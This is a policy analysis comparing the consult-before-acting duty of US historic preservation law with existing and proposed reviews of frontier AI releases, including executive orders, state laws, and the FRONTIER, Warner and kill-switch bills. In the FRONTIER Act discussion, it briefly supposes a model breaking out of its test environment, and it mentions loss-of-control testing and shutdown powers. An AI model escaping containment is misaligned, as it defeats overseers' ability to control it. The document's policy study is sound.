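# A Section 106-style review for frontier AI releases: how a federal duty to consult before acting works, and whether it could govern model releases

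## What Section 106 requires, and why it is compared with AI review

Section 106 of the US National Historic Preservation Act of 1966 requires a federal agency to consider how a project would affect historic places before funding, permitting or carrying it out. The agency must also consult people with a stake in those places. Once it has done both, it may go ahead, even if the project will demolish a historic building. This kind of obligation is called a procedural duty because it dictates the steps before a decision but not the decision itself.

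The Section 106 procedure is relevant to AI because no federal agency has a general power to license or refuse the release of an AI model, and some releases cannot be taken back. A law modeled on Section 106 would create a pre-release consultation duty, under which an agency would have to assess a model's likely harms and consult named parties before release, but would not have to refuse anything. Whether such a duty could do any good depends a lot on how Section 106 itself works. Congress recently amended Section 106 in an Act that became law on December 3, 2026, so most published descriptions of the procedure are now partly out of date.

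### The law of 1966

In the two decades after the Second World War, federal money paid for a lot of demolition. Through its urban renewal program, the federal government subsidized cities that cleared old districts for redevelopment. From 1956 it also paid about nine-tenths of the cost of the interstate highways, which engineers often routed through older neighborhoods. No general law required the agencies behind this spending to consider what would be destroyed. In 1963 the Pennsylvania Railroad began tearing down Pennsylvania Station, its monumental terminal in New York, and the loss helped make preservation a national cause.

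Congress passed the National Historic Preservation Act in October 1966. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that argued for the 2026 changes, says the law was meant to keep federal agencies from harming historic sites without considering the consequences. Public anger was a major reason it passed. Treisman (2026), in *U.S. historic preservation law faces the most serious threat*, reported that critics of the recent changes compare the current backlash to the one that led to the law.

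Section 106 would probably not have applied to the demolition of Penn Station, even though the station is used as a symbol of the law. The railroad was a private company demolishing its own building, and Section 106 applies only to federal decisions. This limit matters for AI because most AI developers are also private companies.

Until December 2026, the official text of Section 106, which GovInfo publishes, required the head of an agency to "take into account" the effect of an undertaking on any historic property before approving federal money or issuing a license. The agency head also had to give the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a small federal agency created by the 1966 Act, "a reasonable opportunity to comment". Neither requirement obliges the agency to preserve a particular place or sets a limit on harm.

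Two terms determine what Section 106 covers. *Historic Properties and Federal Responsibilities*, a Congressional Research Service report (DeSantis 2023), explains that an undertaking is an action that a federal agency carries out, funds or permits, and that the term also includes some programs administered by state or local governments. A historic property is a district, site, building, structure or object that is on the National Register of Historic Places or eligible for it. Because eligible properties count, an agency cannot comply just by checking the Register and must also look for places that nobody has listed yet.

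### The four steps and the people in them

The Council's regulations turn the two commands into a four-step review. At initiation, the agency decides whether it has an undertaking that could affect historic properties, and whom it must consult. At identification, it defines the area of potential effects, where the project may change historic properties, and searches that area for them. At assessment, it decides whether the project would have an adverse effect, meaning that it would diminish the qualities that make a property historic. At resolution, it negotiates over how to avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm, usually reaching a binding memorandum of agreement. Most reviews end before resolution because the agency finds no historic properties or no adverse effect on them.

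The agency runs the review and makes the findings. It consults mainly with the preservation officer, who works for the state or, on tribal land, often for the Tribe. Tribes and Native Hawaiian organizations also have a role whenever a property has religious and cultural significance to them, even if it is far from land they now control. Local governments, the company that wants the permit, and others with a demonstrated interest, such as a neighborhood preservation society, may also take part. All of these are consulting parties with a recognized place in the talks, while the general public can only comment. The Advisory Council writes the rules and usually joins a case only when there is a dispute or the case raises a larger question.

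### A duty without a veto

Section 106 gives nobody a veto over a project. According to the Institute for Progress, the statute does not bar harm to historic properties or require any particular outcome. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency need not even pick the option that best avoids harm. An agency can hear every objection, find none of them persuasive, and still sign the permit. By contrast, a company may not sell a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

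The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (2004), which writes the rules for Section 106 review, amended them mostly in response to court decisions. The courts had held that the Council could not require an agency to change its findings about a project's effects. The Council can still tell an agency that it has misjudged the harm, but the agency can disagree and proceed with the project.

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, the text from the sponsors of the 2026 Act, included a clause to spell out the same idea for the National Environmental Policy Act, the parallel statute that makes agencies study environmental effects. Under the clause, nothing in that statute "mandates a particular outcome".

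The duty still has force, because an agency that skips a step breaks the law, and for decades opponents could sue it for that. Anyone copying the design could easily miss that the agency doing the review usually also has a power to refuse, which comes from outside Section 106. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers can deny a permit to fill a wetland under the Clean Water Act. Section 106 adds information and argument to a decision that an official already had to make and could make either way.

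### What the 2026 Act changed

The amendments were part of a large bill on federal permits, whose supporters complained that many kinds of review were delaying construction. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as S. 5653 on September 30. They later moved its contents into H.R. 2347, a House bill on the taxation of damages for sexual abuse. LegiList's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2025) shows that the Senate passed this version 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House agreed to it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

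*Twelve Provisions That Should Not Become Law* (2026), by a group of environmental and energy law scholars who opposed the bill, criticizes its drafters for holding no hearing and producing no committee report. The missing report matters in practice because lawyers often start there to learn what an unclear phrase was meant to do.

The preservation changes are in Title III of the Act's Division B. In the sponsors' substitute, that title had two sections. Section 2301 covered the review, and section 2302 covered money for the Historic Preservation Fund and grants for tribal preservation officers.

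*BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations* (Barrington, 2026) gives the most detailed account of section 2301's contents. It analyzes S. 5653 for Cultural Heritage Partners, a law firm that campaigned against the bill, and was updated on October 16. The Senate's sponsors then wrote a 494-page amendment. The law scholars said in mid-November that it left the bill's rollback essentially intact, while some supporters said that negotiation had strengthened the duty to consult. Barrington's details are therefore good evidence of the bill as it stood in October but weaker evidence of the law. Descriptions of the later text support some of these details, as noted below.

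The first change is at initiation, where fewer projects now enter review. According to LegiList's summary, the Senate-passed text limits the types of projects that trigger review under the preservation law. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment*, reports that the Act narrowed the meaning of "undertaking". This is the best supported of the changes, and it probably has the widest effect, because a project outside the definition skips all four steps.

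In the identification step, the 2004 regulations require an agency to determine the area of potential effects in consultation with the preservation officer. Under the October bill, Barrington writes, an agency "may consult" Tribes when it draws the area and identifies the properties in it. It would have to ask Tribes for information, but they would have 30 days to supply it. Johansson writes that the enacted law also gave agencies discretion over when tribal consultation is required, including at the stage where they set the scope of a review. If an agency draws the area too small, even careful consultation afterward can miss places the project would affect.

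The October bill would also have counted a tribal place as eligible for protection only if it was an identifiable location or feature where "an event of continuing religious or cultural significance to a living community occurred". Barrington worries that a spring or mountain that matters to a community's ceremonies might fail this test, and so get no review, if no particular event took place there. The bill had no clause protecting earlier findings, so on Barrington's reading agencies could have reconsidered places already on the National Register.

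Under the 2004 regulations, the agency assesses adverse effects in consultation with the preservation officer, who can object to a finding of no harm. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the Advisory Council for an opinion, which the agency must consider but may reject. According to Barrington, the October bill would let the agency decide alone whether a project does harm, and a finding of no harm would end its obligations. Johansson confirms part of this for the enacted law, reporting that the Act also narrowed "adverse effect". Barrington expected the narrower test to exclude damage to views and ceremonial landscapes.

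Once an agency had found harm and moved to resolve it, the October bill would give a Tribe 30 days to respond. If the Tribe missed the deadline, the agency could proceed without it, would not have to reopen its findings if the Tribe rejoined later, and could consult the Advisory Council instead. An official could also decide that other considerations outweighed the harm to a sacred place. This last provision seems to change less than the others, because agencies could already proceed over objections, though Barrington presents it as a serious loss. The bill also directed the Secretary of the Interior to take over tribal preservation offices that fell behind on their work, and it limited what courts could do about violations.

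Supporters read the same bill differently. A Searchlight Institute memorandum that Barrington quotes promised Tribes "a seat from the start of consultation through every major decision". This is partly right, because the bill added Tribes to the text of Section 106, which had not mentioned them before. But the bill's wording supports Barrington's reading at the identification step, because "may consult" does not require consultation. A separate section of the preservation law, which predates the Act, still requires agencies to consult Tribes about properties of religious and cultural significance to them. Barrington argues that this section will not fill the gap because it applies when an agency is "carrying out" Section 106, so its reach may shrink along with the Section 106 process. Agencies, and then perhaps the courts, will decide how much it shrinks.

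The National Trust for Historic Preservation, the largest preservation charity in the country, opposed the title but not the bill's purpose. In *Section 106 and Permitting Reform*, it backed faster and more predictable permitting but said that the bill as written would weaken the preservation law.

### Old regulations under a new statute

Congress changed the statute but not the regulations, so agencies now have to read the two together. The day after the signing, the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation confirmed in its *ACHP Statement on Enactment of BAAJA* that the Act makes "significant changes" to the review and that the 2004 regulations remain in effect. The Council's executive director, Reid Nelson, said the statute prevails where the two conflict. The Council promised interim guidance as soon as possible.

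It will not always be clear whether the enacted text conflicts with the regulations. For example, if it keeps the October wording, an agency "may consult" at a step where the regulations require it to. The agency could obey both by consulting, which suggests that there is no conflict and the regulation still binds. But it could equally argue that Congress gave it a choice that a regulation cannot take away. An agency in a hurry seems more likely to prefer the second reading. Until the guidance arrives, careful agencies will probably keep consulting to be safe.

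The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation was already rewriting the regulations. Its vice chairman sent a draft to the members on July 17, 2026, and asked them to vote by email within a week, according to *Section 106 War Room*, a page Cultural Heritage Partners runs to track and fight the changes. In the draft, the Council (2026) argued that the existing language had caused uncertainty, delay and burdens that the preservation law was never meant to create. The current regulations open with a statement of purpose, which is to "accommodate historic preservation concerns with the needs of Federal undertakings" through consultation. The marked-up text, *Protection of Historic Properties* (Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, 2026), strikes those words, and the process merely "facilitates consultation".

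According to Barrington, the Institute for Progress then told Tribes that they needed the Act to lock in protections before the Council finished its rule. Barrington says the Institute also criticized the draft rule for giving Tribes only 60 days to review an agency's findings and for counting silence as consent. Barrington replied that the bill gave them 30 days. The Council had not finished the rule when the Act passed, and it will presumably have to redo parts of it to fit the new statute.

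Anyone who wants to borrow from Section 106 therefore has two versions to choose from. Nearly all the evidence about how consultation works in practice concerns the 2004 version, which has a long record of reviews, disputes and lawsuits. The December 2026 version has no record, but it shows which parts of a consultation duty Congress was willing to cut once building faster became the priority.

### Frontier models and the forms of release

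A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions, translate a contract and do many other tasks that its developer did not individually plan. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

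Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, which a developer can do in two main ways. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through an interface, such as a chat application or a connection for other companies' software. It can then filter requests, keep logs, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and withdraw the model. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for download. Users can then run the model privately and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

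Developers also use their own models to write code or run research before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. No outside customer is involved, but the model is already running on real systems, and someone could steal its weights.

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, called the example model here, that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The company's engineers have been using it since January. In March the company will offer it through an interface with filters meant to block attacks, and in September it plans to publish the weights. Security teams would use the model to fix their software, but criminals would also use it to break into hospitals that had not yet fixed theirs.

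The example model resembles a building in the path of a highway in several ways. Someone wants to go ahead, for reasons that may be excellent. Most of the people who would bear the harm have no part in the decision, and they know things the decision-makers don't. A hospital's technical staff can say how many weeks they need to patch their systems, much as a Tribe can say what a hillside is used for. Most importantly, objections are far more useful before the act than after it. Once the weights are out in September, finding that they were dangerous is of little use, just as it is of little use to find that a station was beautiful after it has been demolished. This applies less strongly to the March release, because the company could withdraw the model in April, though that would not undo a break-in that happened in the meantime.

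A consultation duty is also politically attractive because it asks less of an agency than licensing does. Under a licensing system, a regulator must be prepared to decide which models are safe enough and must have a standard for deciding, and people who study AI disagree about both. Under a consultation duty, an agency would have to find out what the example model can do, hear from those it could hurt, and put its conclusions on record before March and again before September. It would not have to certify that the model was safe, or take the blame for holding back one that turned out to be harmless. Such a modest duty might not change what the company does, and the preservation record is the longest body of evidence available on that question.

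No known bill or paper proposes to copy Section 106 for AI models, so applying it to them is an analytical exercise, with no drafters to defend the details. Existing and proposed U.S. reviews of frontier models have different starting points, and a consultation duty would have to fit alongside them.

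## The reviews of frontier models that exist or are proposed in the United States

No federal law requires a company to show a frontier model to anyone before releasing it in the United States. The company can choose to show the model to the government under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. California law requires the company to publish some documents about the model, and New York and Illinois will do the same starting January 1, 2027. Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several stronger systems, but none had become law by early December 2026.

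### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about cybersecurity, but Section 3 deals with model releases. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government systems, decides which models qualify.

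The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to secure critical infrastructure.

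The 30 days run before the partners get the model, so the government may see it well ahead of its general release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could give the government access for only a weekend and still stay within the order.

If the company behind the example model joined, the model would probably qualify because it is very good at hacking. A hospital might then get to use it before March to find security flaws in its own systems. The order lists rural hospitals among the operators that agencies should help to get such models. Early access could help the hospital more than a chance to comment would. But the hospital could not insist on being a partner, and it would have no say on whether March was too early. It also could not sue, because the order creates no enforceable rights. A model that was dangerous only because of the information it could provide about biology would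 not be covered, since the tests measure hacking.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. The law firm Ropes & Gray argued in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but still sets up a lot of what pre-release review would need. This seems right, because Congress could make the access compulsory without inventing the tests or finding an agency to run them. Two of the bills below would use the NSA in this way.

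Some developers were already cooperating before the order. OpenAI wrote in a policy blueprint that frontier developers had accepted voluntary White House commitments and arranged pre-release evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints and criticizes that blueprint. By September, a coalition of advocacy groups acknowledged in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had moved forward on voluntary agreements, but argued that these would keep falling short without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

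Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made the same complaint on the day of the signing. In a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". A developer can leave the framework, or never join it, without breaking any rule. The government can also pressure developers through powers separate from the framework. In June, for example, the Commerce Department briefly required export licenses for two Anthropic models.

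### What three states require

State laws are compulsory, but they mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), large developers must publish a framework for managing risks and report safety incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but it can wait until the model's release to do so.

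New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its disclosure rules also take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

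None of these laws creates a licensing system or requires consultation before release. In March the hospital could read what the developer had chosen to write about the example model's risks, minus any redactions. That is useful, but the model would already be available. Unlike in a Section 106 review, the company makes the findings itself, and nobody has to hear objections to them.

The state laws also face federal opposition. According to Mills, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and most of the broad federal proposals would preempt, or override, state rules.

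### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried twice to turn the state approach into federal law. They first released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), in the same week as Trump's order. Its subjects beyond frontier models included workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

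The two sponsors later proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that they introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, and that it went to two House committees.

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by computing power and money:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model, before or at deployment, including the results of its own risk assessments.
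- A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a risk framework, pay for an annual outside audit and register with the Commerce Department.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would also have to hire a verifier with a federal license, which would assess its safety work at least every six months.

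The bill treats the release of a model's weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new report, so the example model's developer would have to file one report in March and another in September. A pre-release consultation duty should probably copy this rule, because the September release, unlike the March one, can't be undone. The bill would also require large developers to send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, so officials might learn about the example model while only the company's engineers were using it.

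The computing threshold is a weaker part of the design. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities out of less computation, so some leading models may already fall below the 10²⁶ figure. The bill would let Commerce raise that figure by regulation, but lowering it to cover those models would take a new law.

Besides requiring disclosure, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to its sponsors' explanation, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a danger of dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand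 a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

This gives the government a way to stop a release without making it approve every release, but the bar is high. A forum essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argues that under the bill the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. On the essay's reading, a developer would have to report any model that broke out of its test environment, even if nobody was harmed. That report alone would not justify an emergency order.

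### Bills that would give the government an early look

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the bill that comes closest to a Section 106 review, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It defines a frontier model by its dangerous abilities, not by computing power. At least 21 days before putting such a model on the market, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, including the weights. The NSA would run a secure test bed where critical infrastructure operators and their software suppliers could try the model on their own systems before its public release. It would also share nonbinding security guidance with the developer.

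A developer that skipped the 21-day step would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. It could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning. The text is loosely drafted. It counts the days a model lacks the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", so a developer already in violation could keep paying because the NSA was slow to write that guidance.

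The bill would give the hospital more than the state laws do. Its technical staff could find out in February what the example model does to their network. But they could not use this knowledge to argue for a later date or a narrower release, because the bill gives them no right to comment and does not require the company to reply. Adding a step for comments and replies would be fairly simple. The NSA could collect written comments from the people who had used the test bed, and the developer could be required to answer them before release.

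Warner's bill would also create an AI Risk Board. Five federal officials would choose members, and the commerce secretary would choose outside experts, including some from AI companies. The board would work out which abilities make a model dangerous and write best practices. It would not review individual models, so its role would resemble the Advisory Council's rule-writing more than a preservation officer's work on a particular project. It would have to give public notice of its meetings but could close them to discuss classified or proprietary information. The bill reserves no seats for hospitals, utilities or anyone else likely to bear the harm.

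The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on September 18 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, has a similar central requirement. As Mills describes it, developers would have to give the NSA full access to a model before release, so that the agency could evaluate the model's usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This evaluation would cover more dangers than the executive order's hacking tests do. Developers would have to allow the evaluation but would not have to win approval.

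An older bill would assign the review to the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. One stated aim of its testing program is to produce options for managing risks that officials do not yet know how to handle. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the review would be mandatory for models above 10²⁶ operations, and developers that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

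OpenAI's June blueprint resembles these bills. It would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This is close to a Section 106 procedural duty, but without the consulting parties. Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI has too few staff to finish on time, there is effectively no review. The October 2026 text of the preservation amendments likewise allowed the process to go ahead when Tribes missed their deadlines.

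Khan's second objection applies to the whole group. The blueprint would have CAISI test for loss of control and for progress in AI that improves AI, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Khan writes that there are no agreed methods even for weapons-related abilities. This is a serious problem for a licensing system, where the test result decides the outcome. It is somewhat less serious for a consultation duty, because an agency can report that the evidence is unclear and let people argue about what to do.

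### Proposals with a power to stop a release

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger proposal. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that they wanted to make companies responsible for designing safe products and to involve the federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. The main negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A later Reuters story, carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), reported that the proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. A developer could challenge a blocking decision in court. The senators had not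 settled how much power the government would have, and Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) emphasizes the government's power to block a release, but the Senate draft falls short of licensing. Licensing would require a company to wait for an official's approval, while the draft, as reported, would let it release its model unless an official said no. The difference matters most when the agency is slow, because under the draft the company could release the model before the agency decided.

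The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would intervene even later. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Such an order would work for the example model in March, when it runs on the company's own computers, but would be close to useless after September, when other people have copies.

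Anthropic has gone furthest among the developers. Khan reports that its June framework, the plan most like licensing, proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

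The November plan moves control to well before release. A review tied to the release date may come too late if a model can speed up work on its successor or if someone could steal it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also leave time to consult people outside the company, if Congress required such consultation.

### The systems compared

| System | Trigger | Reviewer | Parties consulted | Public record | Deadline | Power to stop |
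|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Result on classified hacking tests | NSA and other agencies | Trusted partners get early access | None required | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | None |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations | None before release | None | Risk framework, model report | At or before release | None |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | None before release | None | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | None |
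| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Independent auditor, from 2028 | None | Disclosures on risk | Annual audit | None |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by size | Auditor, licensed verifier | None | Framework, model report, redacted audit | Report at or before release | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Dangerous abilities | NSA | Infrastructure operators may test the model | Registry of models | 21 days before release | None once the NSA has access |
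| American AI Security Act | Most powerful models | NSA | None known | None known | Before release | None known |
| OpenAI blueprint | Severe risk, undefined | CAISI | None known | Company reports | Release may go ahead if CAISI is late | None |
| Senate draft | Unsettled | Commerce Department auditors | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Blocking order, open to court challenge |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier development | Outside testers, evaluators inside labs | None known | None known | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Government may block risky training |

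The state laws are disclosure laws, and so is most of the FRONTIER Act, though it also provides for an emergency stop. Anthropic's June framework is close to licensing, and the Senate draft and Amodei's plan share its main feature, which is that the government can refuse a release. The executive order, the two NSA bills and OpenAI's blueprint are the closest to consultation, because an agency examines the model first and the developer remains free to release it. But the developer deals almost entirely with the government. None of these proposals clearly gives the people who would be harmed a right to be heard on a particular release, which is the part of Section 106 that would be new.

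### Objections and prospects

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for auditors and evaluators and withstand a few months of delay, while a smaller rival may not be able to. Khan made a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to join the frontier.

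Supporters of these rules reply that small companies would not have to follow them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that it covers only the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Khan answered OpenAI that nobody can judge this defense until someone writes down the threshold and says who pays. The FRONTIER Act does specify thresholds, and they are high enough to exempt nearly every startup from the expensive duties. The charge also fits Amodei's waiting period rather poorly, since a wait that applies only to much stronger models would burden the leading companies most.

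Size thresholds do nothing about another kind of capture. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing, and Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. Public comment on the standards would help, but OpenAI's blueprint leaves it out. This risk of capture is one of the better arguments for consulting outsiders, because the agency would at least hear from someone other than the developer.

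Safety groups worry instead that the rules will be too weak. The coalition letter from ARI called for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Its signers ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They would probably consider a pre-release consultation duty inadequate on its own, because it contains no safety standard.

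They also have reason to worry about preemption. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. OpenAI argued that the most important safety problems are national and need a single framework. Khan accepts that a national framework could bring certainty, but only if it is working by the time the state laws stop applying. If Congress preempts first and CAISI takes years to develop its tests, there will be a period with neither the state laws nor a working national framework.

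Trump has shown little interest in a new law. On September 14, he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan. Two weeks later, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. Meanwhile, other senators were working on a smaller bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

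Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the NSA bills will have to reintroduce them. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, will probably become its chair. She has her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

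## The federal decision that would trigger a review

Section 106 applies only to federal decisions. Someone who tears down a historic house on their own land, with their own money and a city permit, has no duty under it, however important the house is. Releasing an AI model usually involves no federal decision either, so even if Congress copied every later step of the procedure, most releases would not trigger a review.

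### The law of undertakings

Until December 2026, a project counted as an undertaking if it had even partial federal funding or needed "a Federal permit, license, or approval". Schifman and Mackenzie (2026), in *Reforming Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act*, a report for the Institute for Progress, conclude that this covered almost everything the government permits or funds, even where the government has only a small part in the overall project. A private power line can become an undertaking because it crosses a strip of federal land or because the Army Corps of Engineers must approve a river crossing. The agency's surveys and negotiations may then extend to parts of the line that no federal official can approve or refuse.

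Schifman and Mackenzie wanted Congress to limit the undertaking to the specific permit, license or grant. A defender of the broad reading would answer that the company could not build the line without the crossing, so the permit helps cause the harm further along the route. That answer is weaker the more easily the company could have routed the line around the river.

Courts have set some limits on what triggers a review. *Sheridan Kalorama Historical Association v. Christopher* (1995) concerned Turkey's plan to demolish and rebuild an embassy building in Washington. The State Department could have disapproved the plan but did not. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that declining to object was not the same as licensing the work, so Section 106 did not apply. In *National Mining Association v. Fowler* (2003), the same court held that state regulation under a federally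 approved program is not enough to bring a project under Section 106.

Review can end early even when an action counts as an undertaking. Under the 2004 regulations, the agency first asks whether this type of activity could affect historic properties if there were any nearby. Hiring staff could not, so the review ends there. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation can also exempt categories in advance, as it did for many electric vehicle chargers, which tend to go into existing parking lots. This screen takes little work because nobody has to search for historic places first. An AI version could screen out a model that only transcribes speech without testing whether it can hack.

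It is not yet clear how much the 2026 Act's narrower definition leaves out. Before the House voted, the National Trust for Historic Preservation warned that the bill would exempt many federally funded projects, including highways and bridges, though the Trust was campaigning against the bill.

The same bill narrowed what counts as a "major federal action", the trigger for environmental review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the version introduced in September would have lengthened the list of actions that do not count. The sponsors then softened one of these exclusions. Projects with Transportation Department money would be excluded only if the federal share was under $10 million, according to a summary by Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW). This rule applies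 to environmental review, not Section 106, but it is a simple way to decide when a federal role is too small to trigger a review.

### Wireless towers and a trigger that an agency can drop

Phone companies build their towers with private money, usually on private land. Their federal licenses let them use radio frequencies across a whole region and generally do not approve individual towers. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept limited power over construction through its registration of tall towers and its environmental rules. It therefore treated tower construction as an undertaking under Section 106, and the D.C. Circuit upheld this approach in *CTIA v. FCC* (2006).

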